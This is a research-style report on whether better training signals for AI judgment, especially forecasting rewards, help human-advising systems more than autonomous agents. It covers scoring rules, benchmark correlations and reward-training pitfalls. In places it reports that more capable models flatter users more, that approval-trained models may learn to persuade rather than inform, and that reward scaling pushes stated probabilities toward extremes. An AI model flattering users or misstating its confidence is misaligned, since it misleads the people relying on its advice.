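# Whether better training signals for AI judgment favor human augmentation or autonomous agents

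## What training signals, advisers and agents are

A training signal is the score or label used during training to mark which of an AI model's outputs were better. Language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, have improved fastest on work such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can score the output without human review. Signals have been much poorer for judgment, which is skill at estimating what is true or likely, and what is worth doing, when there is no quick way to check. People use judgment when they hire someone, prepare for a flood or vote on a budget.

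A model with better judgment could serve as an adviser, an AI system whose output goes to a person who then decides. It could also serve as an agent, an AI system that chooses and carries out a series of actions without a person deciding each one. If better training signals for judgment helped advisers more than agents, developers could use them to steer progress toward augmentation, which means using AI to improve what people decide and do rather than replace them. If the signals helped both equally, or helped agents more, developers couldn't use them this way.

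### Rewards that a program can check

In reinforcement learning, a model tries outputs, receives a reward for each, and becomes more likely to produce the well-rewarded ones. *ReSyn* (2026), a paper on generating training tasks automatically, describes the standard loop. The trainer draws a question, the model writes several candidate answers, and a verifier, a small program attached to that question, gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0. Suppose the task is to write a function that takes a list of dates and returns the latest. The verifier would be a set of unit tests, short checks that run the function on lists whose latest date is already known. If the model writes eight versions and three pass every test, those three earn 1 and the other five earn 0. The trainer then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior, to make answers like the three a little more likely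 and answers like the five a little less likely. The loop repeats with each new question, without anyone having to read the code.

A reward that an automatic check computes in this way is called a verifiable reward. The method's name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes how to train an open language model. *Tulu 3* kept the existing procedure for learning from human feedback but replaced the reward model, a second neural network that predicts which answers people will prefer, with a function that gives a fixed reward for a verifiably correct answer and nothing otherwise. In *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's handbook, Verma (2026) writes that imitation teaches a model form, preference ratings teach it taste, and this method teaches it judgment against a program. That is a narrower sense of "judgment" than the one used here, since the program determines whether an answer is correct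 within seconds.

Learning can stall even with a good check. Group relative policy optimization, a popular algorithm, compares a model's answers to the same question with each other. If all eight versions of the date function fail, none scores higher than the others, and the model learns nothing from that question. For this reason, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), an overview from a statistical standpoint, identifies exploration as the main difficulty, because the model has to happen to produce some correct answers before the reward can favor them.

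The checks can also be wrong. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes false positives, where the verifier accepts a wrong answer, from false negatives, where it rejects a right one. For example, a date function that fails every 29 February could pass a test set with no leap years. In mathematics, a checker can reject a correct answer because the model wrote it in an unexpected format, a problem described in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The textbook's standard is that a reward need not be perfect, but must be reliable enough that optimizing it improves the real task. A training signal for judgment should have to meet that same standard, but not a higher one.

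### Why judgment has lagged

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the domains where software can check correctness: mathematics, code, formal logic, factual questions with answers in a database, and games. Deciding whether to take a job in another city falls well outside these domains.

In this report, judgment has three parts. Forecasting is assigning probabilities to future events. Advice is recommending a course of action to someone making a decision. Deliberation is weighing reasons and values, often among people who disagree, to decide what to do.

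Forecasts, advice and deliberation are hard to check for different reasons. A forecast can be checked once the event happens or fails to happen, and the result can supply a verifiable reward. But this takes time, and one outcome reveals little about whether 70% was the right probability. Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), an essay on using AI to improve how society forms beliefs, points out that systems could generate and resolve many questions about tomorrow's newspaper, but would have no ground truth to train on for events more than a year away. Advice is even harder to check, because its results come late and depend partly on luck, and nobody observes what would have happened had the person chosen otherwise. With deliberation, people may disagree about what a good result would be.

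Developers can fall back on human ratings, and for subjective tasks they must. But a rating measures only whether an answer pleased the rater. Forethought's essay argues that it is easier to measure whether you have persuaded someone than whether you have persuaded them of something true.

Models still learn a good deal of judgment from the text they first train on, and some from practice on other tasks. How much practice on checkable tasks improves judgment on other tasks is an open question. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) compared training runs that ended with nearly identical accuracy on checkable problems. Their scores on one benchmark of open-ended chat still ranged from 29.9 to 61.2, depending on how the model had trained. Chatting well is different from giving sound advice, but the result suggests that skill at checkable work leaves much of a model's open-ended quality undetermined,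 so a better training signal could matter.

### One model, two uses

Adviser and agent sound like two products. More often they are two ways of using one model.

The same model can be an adviser or an agent without being retrained. Suppose a hospital's saline supplier may miss deliveries this winter, and the purchasing manager asks a model whether to order from a second supplier. The model estimates a 30% chance of a shortage, weighs the cost of extra stock against the cost of running out, and recommends buying six weeks' supply. The manager remembers that the storeroom is half full of something else and orders three weeks' supply. The model is an adviser here because the manager decides what to order. It would be an agent if the manager instead told it to keep the hospital in saline and gave it access to the ordering software. It would then make the same 30% estimate, compare prices, order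 six weeks' supply, read the confirmation, and review the question again on Monday.

The only changes were to the software around the model, which developers call scaffolding, and to the person's role. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), which accompanies a paper on AI applications that reduce catastrophic risk, distinguishes agents built by scaffolding a language model from agents that developers train end to end for the purpose. An agent trained end to end may come to differ from the model that gives advice, so the overlap between advisers and agents is incomplete. With a scaffolded agent, a better estimate of the shortage reaches the manager and the ordering loop on the same day.

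The hope is that better training signals for judgment would improve human decisions more than they would strengthen agents, because people need the most help with judgment and agents already learn from good signals in fields such as coding. Forecasters, policy staff and citizens' assemblies would then get better advice before agents became much more powerful. The worry is that agents also have to predict what will happen and choose what is worth doing, so the same signals would directly improve them too. Money meant for advisers would then mainly fund more capable agents, with some improvement in advice as a secondary effect.

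### Differential progress

The idea of favoring some technologies over others, without stopping any, goes back at least to Bostrom (2002), a paper on threats to human survival by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He doubted that bans could hold back a technology with large commercial potential, but he thought people could influence the pace of different technologies and perhaps their order of arrival. He proposed slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of the others, and called this policy differential technological development. For example, vaccines should be developed before engineered pathogens.

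In that paper, Bostrom treated a development that advances offense and defense equally as neutral for security, unless a responsible country made it. He also named intelligence augmentation among the technologies most worth promoting because it would help against many threats at once, though he conceded in a footnote that it would make wicked people better at being wicked.

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon later widened the idea to differential intellectual progress, which prioritizes risk-reducing ideas of every kind over risk-increasing ones and includes technology as a special case. An explainer for Convergence Analysis used the still broader term "differential progress", which also covers changes such as the spread of democracy. A commenter on the explainer noted that economists have a similar literature on "directed technical change", mostly about wage inequality. Sandbrink, Hobbs and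 colleagues have since developed the concept academically under the name "differential technology development".

As early as 2013, Center on Long-Term Risk's *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project* relayed a suggestion from the researcher Carl Shulman that forecasting tournaments and prediction markets could help institutions react sensibly to AI. The essay also raised the objection that such tools would indirectly speed up technology and might accelerate arms races if militaries used them. A richer world may well be a wiser one, but in the essay's view the important quantity is how much wisdom the world gains for each unit of growth.

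### What would count as a differential signal

A ratio is the right starting point for training signals too. Let H be the quality of the decisions that people make with an adviser's help, and let G be what agents achieve alone. H depends partly on people's own skill and partly on uplift, which is how much better a person decides with the AI than without it. Over some period, ordinary training adds h₀ to H and g₀ to G. Training with a new signal, at the same cost, adds h₁ and g₁. Claims that the new signal "favors people" can then mean at least three things:

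- *Strict:* only H rises, so h₁ is above zero and g₁ is zero.
- *Relative:* H rises more relative to G than under ordinary training, so h₁/g₁ is greater than h₀/g₀.
- *Early:* H reaches some useful level sooner than it would have under ordinary training, whatever the ratio is in the end.

In this report, a differential signal is one that passes the relative test. The strict test is very hard to pass when one model does both jobs, and a signal can pass the early test even if it speeds up agents just as much.

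A training program can pass the relative test but fail the strict one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a year of ordinary training adds 4 to H and 10 to G, while a year of training on forecasting adds 6 to H and 9 to G. The ratio of H's gain to G's rises from 0.4 to 0.67, so the forecasting program passes the relative test. It fails the strict test by a wide margin because agents still gain 9, which is nearly as much as with ordinary training and more than people gain.

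The ratios mean little on their own because H and G have no common unit. Halving the unit for G would change them to 0.2 and 0.33, but the program's ratio would still be about 1.67 times the ordinary one. The difference between the two gains does depend on the units, which is a good reason to distrust any claim that people gained more than agents in absolute terms.

For the early test, suppose that the gains accrue steadily and that some purpose, such as negotiating a treaty on AI, needs H to rise by 6. Ordinary training gets there in eighteen months, by which time agents have gained 15. The forecasting program gets there in twelve months, with agents having gained 9. A third program that doubles the pace of ordinary training, adding 8 to H and 20 to G in a year, would get there in nine months, but agents would also have gained 15 by then. The third program is therefore the best of the three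 if the deadline is a calendar date, but no better than ordinary training if the deadline is when agents reach some dangerous level of ability.

The verdict also turns on money. Forethought's appendices warn that investment in a useful application may only displace work that the market would have paid for anyway. With the same invented numbers, and assuming that two programs cost the same and that their gains simply add up, funding for the forecasting program could have any of these effects:

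| Where the money comes from | Gains without the funding (H, G) | Gains with it (H, G) | Net effect on H | Net effect on G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diverted from ordinary training | 4, 10 | 6, 9 | +2 | −1 |
| Added on top of ordinary training | 4, 10 | 10, 19 | +6 | +9 |
| A grant for a program the developer would have run anyway, with the savings going to ordinary training | 6, 9 | 10, 19 | +4 | +10 |

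Diverting the money leaves agents slightly weaker. Adding it makes them much stronger, although the overall ratio still improves from 0.4 to about 0.53. Someone who fears capable agents as such would therefore welcome the diversion and oppose the addition, but someone who mainly fears that people will handle capable agents foolishly might prefer the addition because it improves H three times as much. The grant in the last row has in effect paid for a year of ordinary training, regardless of how good the forecasting program is.

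As a remedy, Forethought suggests funding applications that the market offers little incentive to develop. The appendices add that the market may take a year or two to compensate, and that an acceleration can still be vital if it comes at a crucial time, even if its effect later disappears.

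## Why a signal for judgment might favor advisers

Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), by Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt, argues for choosing which AI applications arrive first. They accept that the market will build most valuable applications soon after these become feasible, and find it hard to imagine anyone speeding one up by decades. But they think a few months could matter while AI is improving quickly, because a small speed-up could let a capability that reduces a risk arrive before the capability that creates it. For example, a few months could determine whether a government has a trusted forecasting tool before it has to decide what to do about AI systems that conduct research by themselves.

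They propose speeding up applications that include forecasting, fact-checking, help with moral reflection and support for negotiators. Their methods include collecting better data and defining better ways to grade performance, which in practice means better training signals. They add that people can usually do this work unilaterally, whereas delaying a harmful application more often requires consensus.

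For a training signal to give advisers this kind of lead, four things have to be true. Developers must be able to improve judgment without improving other capabilities nearly as fast. The lack of a signal must be what holds judgment back. Companies must be unwilling or slow to supply the signal themselves. And the gain has to last long enough to matter. Each condition is plausible for some kinds of judgment, but it is hard to find one kind for which all four clearly hold.

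### Understanding and building

In his Forethought essay on AI for epistemics, Lukas Finnveden gives a reason to think that judgment can advance separately. He contrasts understanding and predicting the world with building new technologies. His main examples of understanding are forecasting, policy development, geopolitical strategy and philosophy, and his examples of building are coding, AI research, biological research and robotics.

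Finnveden sees four differences. People who build technology usually get better feedback, since they can test, for example, whether a pump moves water. They can more often make precise mathematical models, and those models are more useful to them. Their work is more specialized and modular, whereas someone assessing a peace deal has to combine history, economics and the temperaments of the negotiators. Their work is also usually less political, so they have less need to correct for political bias. Finnveden concedes that all four have exceptions and claims only that the differences hold often enough to change which methods work best. This may give people a chance to improve the methods for understanding first.

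The contrast helps explain why coding got ahead, but it gives less reason to expect advisers to gain more than agents, because an agent negotiating supply contracts also has to predict what the other side will accept.

Two other contrasts in the same essay are closer to the distinction between advisers and agents. One compares how well an AI can persuade people of true things with how well it can persuade them of anything. The other compares the knowledge developers can get from an AI for their own goals with the knowledge the AI can use for its goals. Getting better at showing a skeptical reader why a true claim is true helps an adviser much more than an agent whose reasoning nobody reads.

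Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography and decision theory, has questioned whether AI models can learn to reason well in data-poor fields without becoming much more capable in general. He raised the question in an interview with Forethought about whether the wisdom of leading models must lag dangerously behind their ability in coding, mathematics and science. He attributed the lag to how models learn. They need far more data than people do and compensate by training on far more, so they become superhuman where data or feedback is plentiful and fall behind in philosophy and long-range strategy. Good reasoning in data-poor fields might therefore require models that learn from as little data as people do, and such models would be better at nearly everything. If the two can't be separated, he asked, what would stop work on judgment from succeeding before the world is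 ready for it in other areas, such as AI alignment?

In reply, an advocate of AI advisers granted much of the point. The advocate wrote that judgment would outpace general capability only if somebody changed how models learn, invested heavily in data and feedback on reasoning that is hard to grade, or built extensive scaffolding to draw better reasoning out of existing models. The advocate liked the idea of better data and feedback but had no examples ready.

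Agents would gain different amounts from each of these. Models that learn from less data would fail the strict test, since agents would improve too, but they might still pass the relative test because efficient learning helps most where data are scarce. Data and feedback on hard-to-grade reasoning would amount to a training signal for judgment, and nobody can say in advance how much agents would gain from it. Scaffolding doesn't change the model, so agents gain nothing from it until someone builds the same scaffolding around them.

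### What benchmark correlations show

If judgment were just a product of general capability, the most capable models would also have the best judgment. Researchers can test this with benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for scoring models.

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) developed a method for the related question of whether AI safety tests measure anything beyond general capability. They took 26 chat models and 12 ordinary benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores along which the models differ most, to give each model a single capabilities score. This score captured 70.8% of the variance. They then computed the rank correlation between the capabilities score and each safety test, which is 100% when both rank the models in the same order, 0% when the rankings are unrelated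 and −100% when one reverses the other. Ordinary benchmarks correlated with each other at 67.5% on average, and Ren and colleagues counted anything below 40% as low.

Several of the tests measure things that a good adviser needs. A positive figure in this table means that more capable models did better:

| Test | What it measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score on an exam | Squared error of the model's probabilities | 95.5% (with accuracy on the exam) |
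| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| Chatbot Arena | Winning users' votes against another model | 62.1% |
| Calibration error on the same exam | Gap between stated confidence and how often the model is right | 20.1% (with accuracy on the exam) |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating back the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

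The models date from 2024 or earlier, and many were small even then, so the pattern is more useful than the exact figures. More capable models knew more, but their calibration, meaning how closely their stated probabilities matched how often events happened, was barely better, and they were more prone to flatter users. Ren and colleagues also found that calibration error was 11.5% higher on average in chat models than in base models, which have not yet been trained to be assistants. Ordinary training seems to have damaged a part of judgment that people rely on when they take advice.

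The Brier score needs more attention because it is an obvious candidate for a forecasting reward. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. Suppose that events to which a forecaster gives probability c happen with frequency q. Then:

average Brier score = average of (q − c)² + average of q(1 − q)

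The first term is calibration error. The second, called refinement, shrinks as the forecaster gets better at separating likely events from unlikely ones. If fifty of a hundred events will happen and Ana says 50% for each, she is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.25. Ben says 90% for fifty of the events, of which forty happen, and 10% for the other fifty, of which ten happen. He is overconfident, with a calibration error of 0.01, but his refinement term is 0.16, so his total is 0.17, which is lower, and therefore better, than Ana's.

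Models' Brier scores also differ mainly because of differences in knowledge. Ren and colleagues therefore call the score misleading for comparing calibration across models, although it may isolate calibration when comparing techniques on a single model. When a developer announces a model with a much better Brier score, the improvement may come entirely from added knowledge.

Ren and colleagues also found it hard to predict which safety tests would be independent of capability, and they distrust intuitive arguments about this. Finnveden's four differences are also an intuitive argument, though they sound sensible.

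Later work on ordinary benchmarks has mostly confirmed that scores are correlated. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, and 0.68 between pairs from different categories, such as mathematics and coding. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that all 28 correlations among eight benchmarks were positive. Researchers agree less on how many underlying abilities these patterns reflect. According to the *ADELE technical blog*, studies have found one, two or three, mainly because they sampled different models and too narrow a range of benchmarks.

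Agent skills are one exception to the general pattern. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* attributes about half the variance in benchmark scores to a general component. A second component, only borderline significant, is higher in models that do well at operating computers and completing office tasks but less well at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude, whose developer, Anthropic, had concentrated on agentic coding. This suggests that developers can improve agent skills somewhat more than other skills by investing in them. The same might be true of judgment, though a single borderline component is weak evidence.

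Forecasting has the best scoring methods of any part of judgment, and forecasting accuracy also rises with general capability. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested 17 models on questions about future events. The models' Brier scores, where lower is better, fell as their Chatbot Arena ratings rose (correlation −0.68), so the models that users preferred also tended to forecast better.

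*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) tested forecasting in a strategy game instead of the real world. Models read a report on the state of play at turn 60 and predicted events up to 210 turns later. The researchers then ran the game forward and scored the predictions. Across 30 models, the strength of the correlation between these scores and the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 39 benchmarks into one number, was 0.48. That is well below the figure for a typical pair of ordinary benchmarks, but it is weak evidence that forecasting is partly a separate skill, because the correlation with ForecastBench's own data-based questions was only 0.43. If forecasting were a distinct skill, two forecasting tests should agree with each other better than one of them agrees with an index of general capability.

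Noise is the more likely explanation for both figures. A forecaster who says 50% every time scores 0.25, and the nine models that Lee and colleagues report in detail averaged between 0.220 and 0.313. Scores this close to guessing depend heavily on chance, which pulls any correlation toward zero, so a low correlation may mean only that the test measures a skill badly, not that the skill is separate.

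*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) tested how well models could predict the outcomes of new ventures, and its results are more encouraging for advisers. Models with higher scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level reasoning, tended to predict better, but success had no statistically significant link with scores on a coding benchmark or a benchmark of broad factual knowledge. Verifiable rewards have worked best in coding, so this is consistent with the idea that training for code improves coding more than strategic judgment. However, the comparison was exploratory, and the lack of a statistically significant link does not rule one out.

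Even a perfect correlation among existing models between the quality of assisted decisions, H, and what agents achieve alone, G, would not rule out a training signal that favors advisers, because it would reflect only the training that developers have already chosen. In the invented figures used earlier, a year of ordinary training adds 4 to H and 10 to G. Five models with one to five years of this training would have gained 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20 in H, and 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 in G, a correlation of exactly 1. But none of the five has been through the forecasting program, which adds 6 to H and 9 to G in a year, so their scores can't be used to predict its effects.

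Epoch AI describes two worlds that would produce nearly the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs how well a model does at everything, and developers can only raise that ability. In the "contingent" world, models have many unrelated abilities that each take separate work, but the scores still rise together because customers want all of these abilities and developers pay to improve them. A signal for judgment could favor advisers only in the contingent world, because in the deep world it would help agents too or help nobody.

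There are other reasons not to read too much into a high correlation. Epoch AI points out that models released years apart will rank in much the same order on almost any benchmark, so mixing old and new models inflates the correlation. Developers and researchers also design benchmarks around what current models can and can't do, and *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* warns that measures may agree because they share an artifact. Epoch AI also cautions that a highly specialized model may score low on its index but be very capable in its field.

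Ordinary progress also improves forecasting scores, so a better score is not evidence that a training signal improves judgment more than general capability. A developer would have to show that the signal raised judgment above the level that the model's general capability predicts. The only convincing way to do that is to train a model with the signal and measure both its judgment and its general capability.

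### Whether the signal is what is missing

Even if judgment can advance separately, it might still lag for reasons that no training signal can fix. According to Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics*, AI tools that help people work out what is true were held back two years earlier mainly because the underlying models weren't good enough. Now the shortage is mostly of effort, since developers could build several useful tools on existing models but haven't. As AI does more of the research and programming, Forethought expects effort to become less scarce and the main shortages to be computing power, people's trust, and ground truth, meaning some way to tell a good output from a bad one.

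On this account, the missing signal matters mainly later, when developers try to make a tool very good, because they can't train for excellence without a way to recognize it. Before then, most tools can become fairly useful by relying on the sensible judgments that models already make. For example, a tool that reminded the hospital's purchasing manager to check the storeroom before ordering saline would need no new reward.

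The quality of the signal also matters much more for some kinds of judgment than for others. Forethought expects automated research to improve forecasting without severe problems establishing ground truth. That is much harder in conceptual research. If a model offers a new account of what makes a mind conscious, readers can't easily tell whether it clarifies anything or merely satisfies them. Training on their approval could easily teach the model to persuade. A bad signal may be worse than none here, since it could produce a powerful tool that misleads people without their noticing.

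Developers can buy better labels from people, but Forethought expects human judgment to become disproportionately expensive as machines take over the rest of the work. Developers can also use AI systems as judges, but they would then have to make sure that small errors in the first judge shrink rather than grow as later systems learn from it.

Some of what looks like missing judgment may be knowledge that a model has but that doesn't appear in its output. Finnveden gives the example of an AI trained to predict the stock market, which might develop interesting hypotheses about the world while its developer sees only a list of projected prices. He expects work on forecasting and strategic analysis to partly raise models' ability and partly draw out ability they already have, though he isn't fully confident that the balance would be favorable.

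If a trading agent already acts on those hypotheses, training it to explain them helps a human investor a lot but the agent only a little. The signal would then train disclosure more than judgment, and the argument that it favors advisers over agents would be stronger. If the model lacks the hypotheses, training has to create them, and agents can use them as soon as people can.

There are obstacles outside the model as well. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt mention poor interfaces, reputational problems, and institutions that aren't ready to adopt a tool. A ministry that bars staff from using AI for policy work will get nothing from a better-trained adviser until it changes its rules.

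### What companies will pay for

Even a signal that works as hoped adds little if companies would have produced it anyway. Finnveden lists this as one of two main reasons a project to improve judgment might become irrelevant. Companies already have huge incentives to learn how to train models on synthetic data, which the models generate themselves, and to make agents that can pursue longer tasks and use software designed for people. He expects this work to significantly improve models' ability to find and assess information, so he advises outsiders not to prioritize that work. But if ordinary work on agents already improves advice a good deal, a special signal for judgment has to beat a higher baseline.

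Finnveden is unsure whether companies would pay for judgment as such. He can imagine leading AI projects making continuous efforts to turn their models into strong forecasters and strategic analysts, but also using them almost exclusively for other things, such as technical research. He takes his ability to imagine both as weak evidence that the outcome is still open, though he admits it may only reflect his own ignorance.

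Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt argue that money and talent are still flowing into AI because people haven't yet taken all the available opportunities, so some useful applications must still be unbuilt. Outside money might speed up the most obviously profitable or fashionable ones by only a few weeks or months. For applications that are less profitable, harder to envision or blocked by something else, they think the gain could be many months or even years.

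There is little evidence about what developers buy. Epoch AI reports that they are investing heavily in specialized data for particular industries, including reinforcement learning environments, which are settings where models practice tasks. It takes this spending as a sign that skill may not spread easily between fields, since developers would have less need to buy practice in each field if it did. It acknowledges that developers might be buying the environments even though the training also spreads well.

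The spending has mixed implications for advisers. It suggests that companies can improve chosen skills by paying for them, which supports the idea of improving judgment separately. But companies also already pay for training signals in fields where customers want results. Some of that money may improve advice, since insurance and law both involve judgment, but Epoch AI gives no breakdown of the spending.

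The claim that companies won't pay looks weak for forecasting. Forethought thinks the appetite for investment probably already exists and that good forecasting tools will win users by building a visible track record. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments, led the table with a Brier score of 0.086. The two best AI systems, an ensemble from CassiAI and a model from the major developer xAI, tied at 0.103. A donor who wants to speed up AI forecasting would clearly be joining others already working on it, though xAI's high place in the table doesn't prove that it trained its model to forecast.

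The best opportunities for donors are probably in policy analysis and long-range advice, where people can assess quality, but only slowly and at some expense. Companies have reason to supply the training signal themselves when outcomes come quickly and are easy to check. When nobody can tell good work from bad, a donor doesn't know what signal to fund.

A company might also supply the wrong signal. Forethought warns that whoever builds these tools will shape them through thousands of small design decisions, and that a company's interest in engagement or profit may influence the result. How often customers return is a commercially sensible signal for training an adviser, but an adviser trained on it might not help customers make better decisions.

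### Whether the gain would last

The other threat on Finnveden's list is the bitter lesson, the computer scientist Richard Sutton's name for a pattern in the history of AI. Researchers get an early improvement by building human knowledge of a problem into a system, but then a more general method that uses more computing power overtakes it. Epoch AI notes that language models trained to predict the next word of fairly raw web text overtook specialized models on one language task after another.

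Something similar could happen to forecasting. A team today might write a program that makes a model look up how often similar events have happened, then search the news, then adjust its estimate. Finnveden expects future forecasting systems not to follow a fixed sequence of steps. They would still consider how often similar events happen, but only when it seemed useful, as a human forecaster does. The team's program would then be obsolete, and advisers would lose any lead it had given them.

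He therefore recommends work that becomes more valuable as computing power gets cheaper. One example is generating forecasting questions automatically, because more computing power means more questions and more practice. Benchmarks can also last, since they may inspire people to improve models for years.

The features that make a training signal durable also make it easy to use for agents. A hand-built forecasting program may serve only the analysts it was written for, but it will soon be out of date. A method that turns computing power into millions of scored forecasts will stay useful, but any company can use it to train the general model that runs its agents. A durable signal is therefore less likely to improve judgment without also improving agents, and less likely to be something companies wouldn't develop themselves.

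A temporary lead could still be enough if it comes at a crucial time. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt note that it may also help produce something more lasting, such as better training data. Finnveden adds that people working on a short-lived project may learn how to improve later models faster. An early demonstration could also prompt governments and AI companies to invest in better tools. A signal has to pass only the early test to bring these benefits.

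The more ambitious argument is that early differences in how well a society reasons can perpetuate themselves. Finnveden observes that people often choose to learn the truth when the choice is clear. But people who reason badly may not be able to tell which methods lead to it, so they may keep using bad ones. He also thinks people are more willing to support a new method before they know its conclusions, because they expect it to confirm what they already believe. A legislature might agree to fund an impartial AI analyst this year, then refuse next year after the analyst has criticized the majority's budget.

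Finnveden calls these plausibility arguments and considers them less solid than his case that good reasoning matters. They also apply to bad tools. Trust and adoption reinforce each other, and Forethought worries that a mediocre tool could win trust early and keep it, partly because of commercial incentives to make it recommend itself over rivals. But Forethought doubts that holding back would help, since some tool will get the first-mover advantage anyway. It thinks people who worry about this danger might make things worse by leaving the work to those who don't.

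## What rewards for forecasting teach a model

Forecasting is the part of judgment that developers can already reward automatically. Several groups have trained models on such rewards since 2025. Their results are the best evidence so far on whether a better training signal for judgment helps advisers, agents or both.

### From a dated question to an update

Most groups train on events that are already over, because waiting for new outcomes would make each training example take days or weeks. They therefore have to hide the outcomes from the model. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) describe the procedure clearly in *Future-as-Label*, though they work for Lightning Rod Labs, which offers a platform for generating this kind of data and so has an interest in the method.

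Suppose an accident has closed a port, and the question, dated 10 October 2024, is whether it will reopen by 1 November. Training then goes like this:

1. The trainer gives the model the question and news articles published by 10 October. The event must also be more recent than the text the model first trained on, or the model could simply remember what happened.
2. The model reasons about the evidence and states a probability. It does this four times, with different reasoning each time.
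3. A separate model, which never sees the forecasts, reads later news and determines whether the port reopened.
4. A formula turns each probability, together with the outcome, into a reward.
5. The trainer subtracts the average reward of the four attempts from each one and updates the model in favor of the reasoning that scored above average.

Suppose the four attempts give 20%, 30%, 40% and 60%, and the port stays closed. Under the Brier score, their penalties are 0.04, 0.09, 0.16 and 0.36. The update reinforces the reasoning behind 20% most, even if 30% was the best estimate anyone could have made on 10 October. Training moves the model toward 30% only over many similar questions, because the event happens in three out of ten of them, and in those cases the update reinforces the reasoning behind the highest forecast most.

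### Why honest probabilities score best

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule. As *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) explains, this means that a forecaster who wants the best score has an incentive to state its true belief. A short calculation shows why. Let q be the real chance of the event and p the stated probability. The penalty is (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it doesn't, so on average:

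expected penalty = q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The second term doesn't depend on p, and the first is zero only when p equals q. If the port has a 30% chance of reopening, a forecast of 30% receives an average penalty of 0.21. Forecasts of 10% and 50% both receive 0.25, and a forecast of 0% receives 0.30.

Some sensible-looking penalties don't work this way. If the trainer used the plain difference between the probability and the outcome, the expected penalty for the port would be 0.3 + 0.4p, so the best forecast would be 0%. A model trained on that penalty would learn to round every probability to 0% or 100%, whichever is closer.

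Turtel and colleagues use another proper rule, the log score, which is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. It penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily. A forecaster who gives 0.1% to an event that then happens scores −6.9, while one who gives it 50% scores −0.69.

### Why some forecasts drift toward 0% and 100%

Some training runs produce extreme probabilities even with a proper scoring rule. One cause is training on the same questions too many times. In *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025) warn that this may move a model's forecasts toward 0% or 100%, which they take as a sign that the model is no longer searching and reasoning properly. Developers can stop training early or show the model each question only once.

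The other cause is how group relative policy optimization, the algorithm behind all these experiments, scales rewards. Its standard version subtracts the group's average reward, then divides by the spread of rewards within the group. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, show that this division can change which probability receives the highest reward.

Suppose the model's attempts are all close to 30%. If the port stays closed, their penalties are close together, so dividing by the small spread enlarges the update. If the port reopens, the penalties are further apart, and the division shrinks the update. The more likely outcome therefore counts for too much. Ye and colleagues derive a formula that, in this case, turns a true chance of 30% into a target of about 16%. Once the model has moved to 16%, the target falls to about 7%, and it keeps falling toward zero.

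Ye and colleagues tested training with and without the division, and found that the division steadily worsened the Brier and log scores but left the share of correct top choices about the same. The forecasts became too extreme in their runs, although they note that the distortion could also flatten forecasts when there are several possible outcomes. A developer who checked only accuracy would have missed this damage, which would mislead a person relying on the stated probabilities. Leaving out the division, as Turtel's group also did, fixes the problem.

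### Training with the evidence supplied

Turtel and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, on 5,120 yes-or-no questions generated from news. They tested it on 293 questions that people had written for Metaculus, a forecasting platform. Training lowered the model's Brier score from 0.247 to 0.179 and its calibration error from 0.218 to 0.104. A model from the same family with seven times as many parameters but no forecasting training had a Brier score of 0.211. Taking the median of seven forecasts from the untrained model lowered its score only slightly, to 0.239.

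These are large gains, but from a low starting point. Always answering 50% would have scored 0.25, and the untrained model barely beat that. On the log score, it did worse than always answering 50%.

In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) wanted questions with more than two possible answers, because a model can get a yes-or-no question right half the time with bad reasoning. They started with about 248,000 news articles. One model wrote up to three questions per article, such as who would become Ukraine's next prime minister, and another rejected the unsuitable ones. About 52,000 of the 745,000 questions were kept. Over 40% of the questions selected at an intermediate stage contained the answer, and a model trained with these leaks left in became worse at forecasting.

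The trained model, OpenForecaster, gives an answer and a probability p that the answer is right. A right answer earns 1 − (1 − p)² and a wrong one earns −p². This rule also rewards honest probabilities, but when training used it alone, the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time. If the best guess has a 5% chance of being right, an honest forecaster earns only 0.0025 on average by making it and nothing by declining, so the rule gave little incentive to guess. Chandak and colleagues added 1 to the reward for every correct answer, which raised the average reward for the same guess to 0.0525, and the "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%. The bonus doesn't depend on the stated probability, so an honest probability still earns the most on average. When they rewarded correct answers alone, accuracy rose but calibration became poor.

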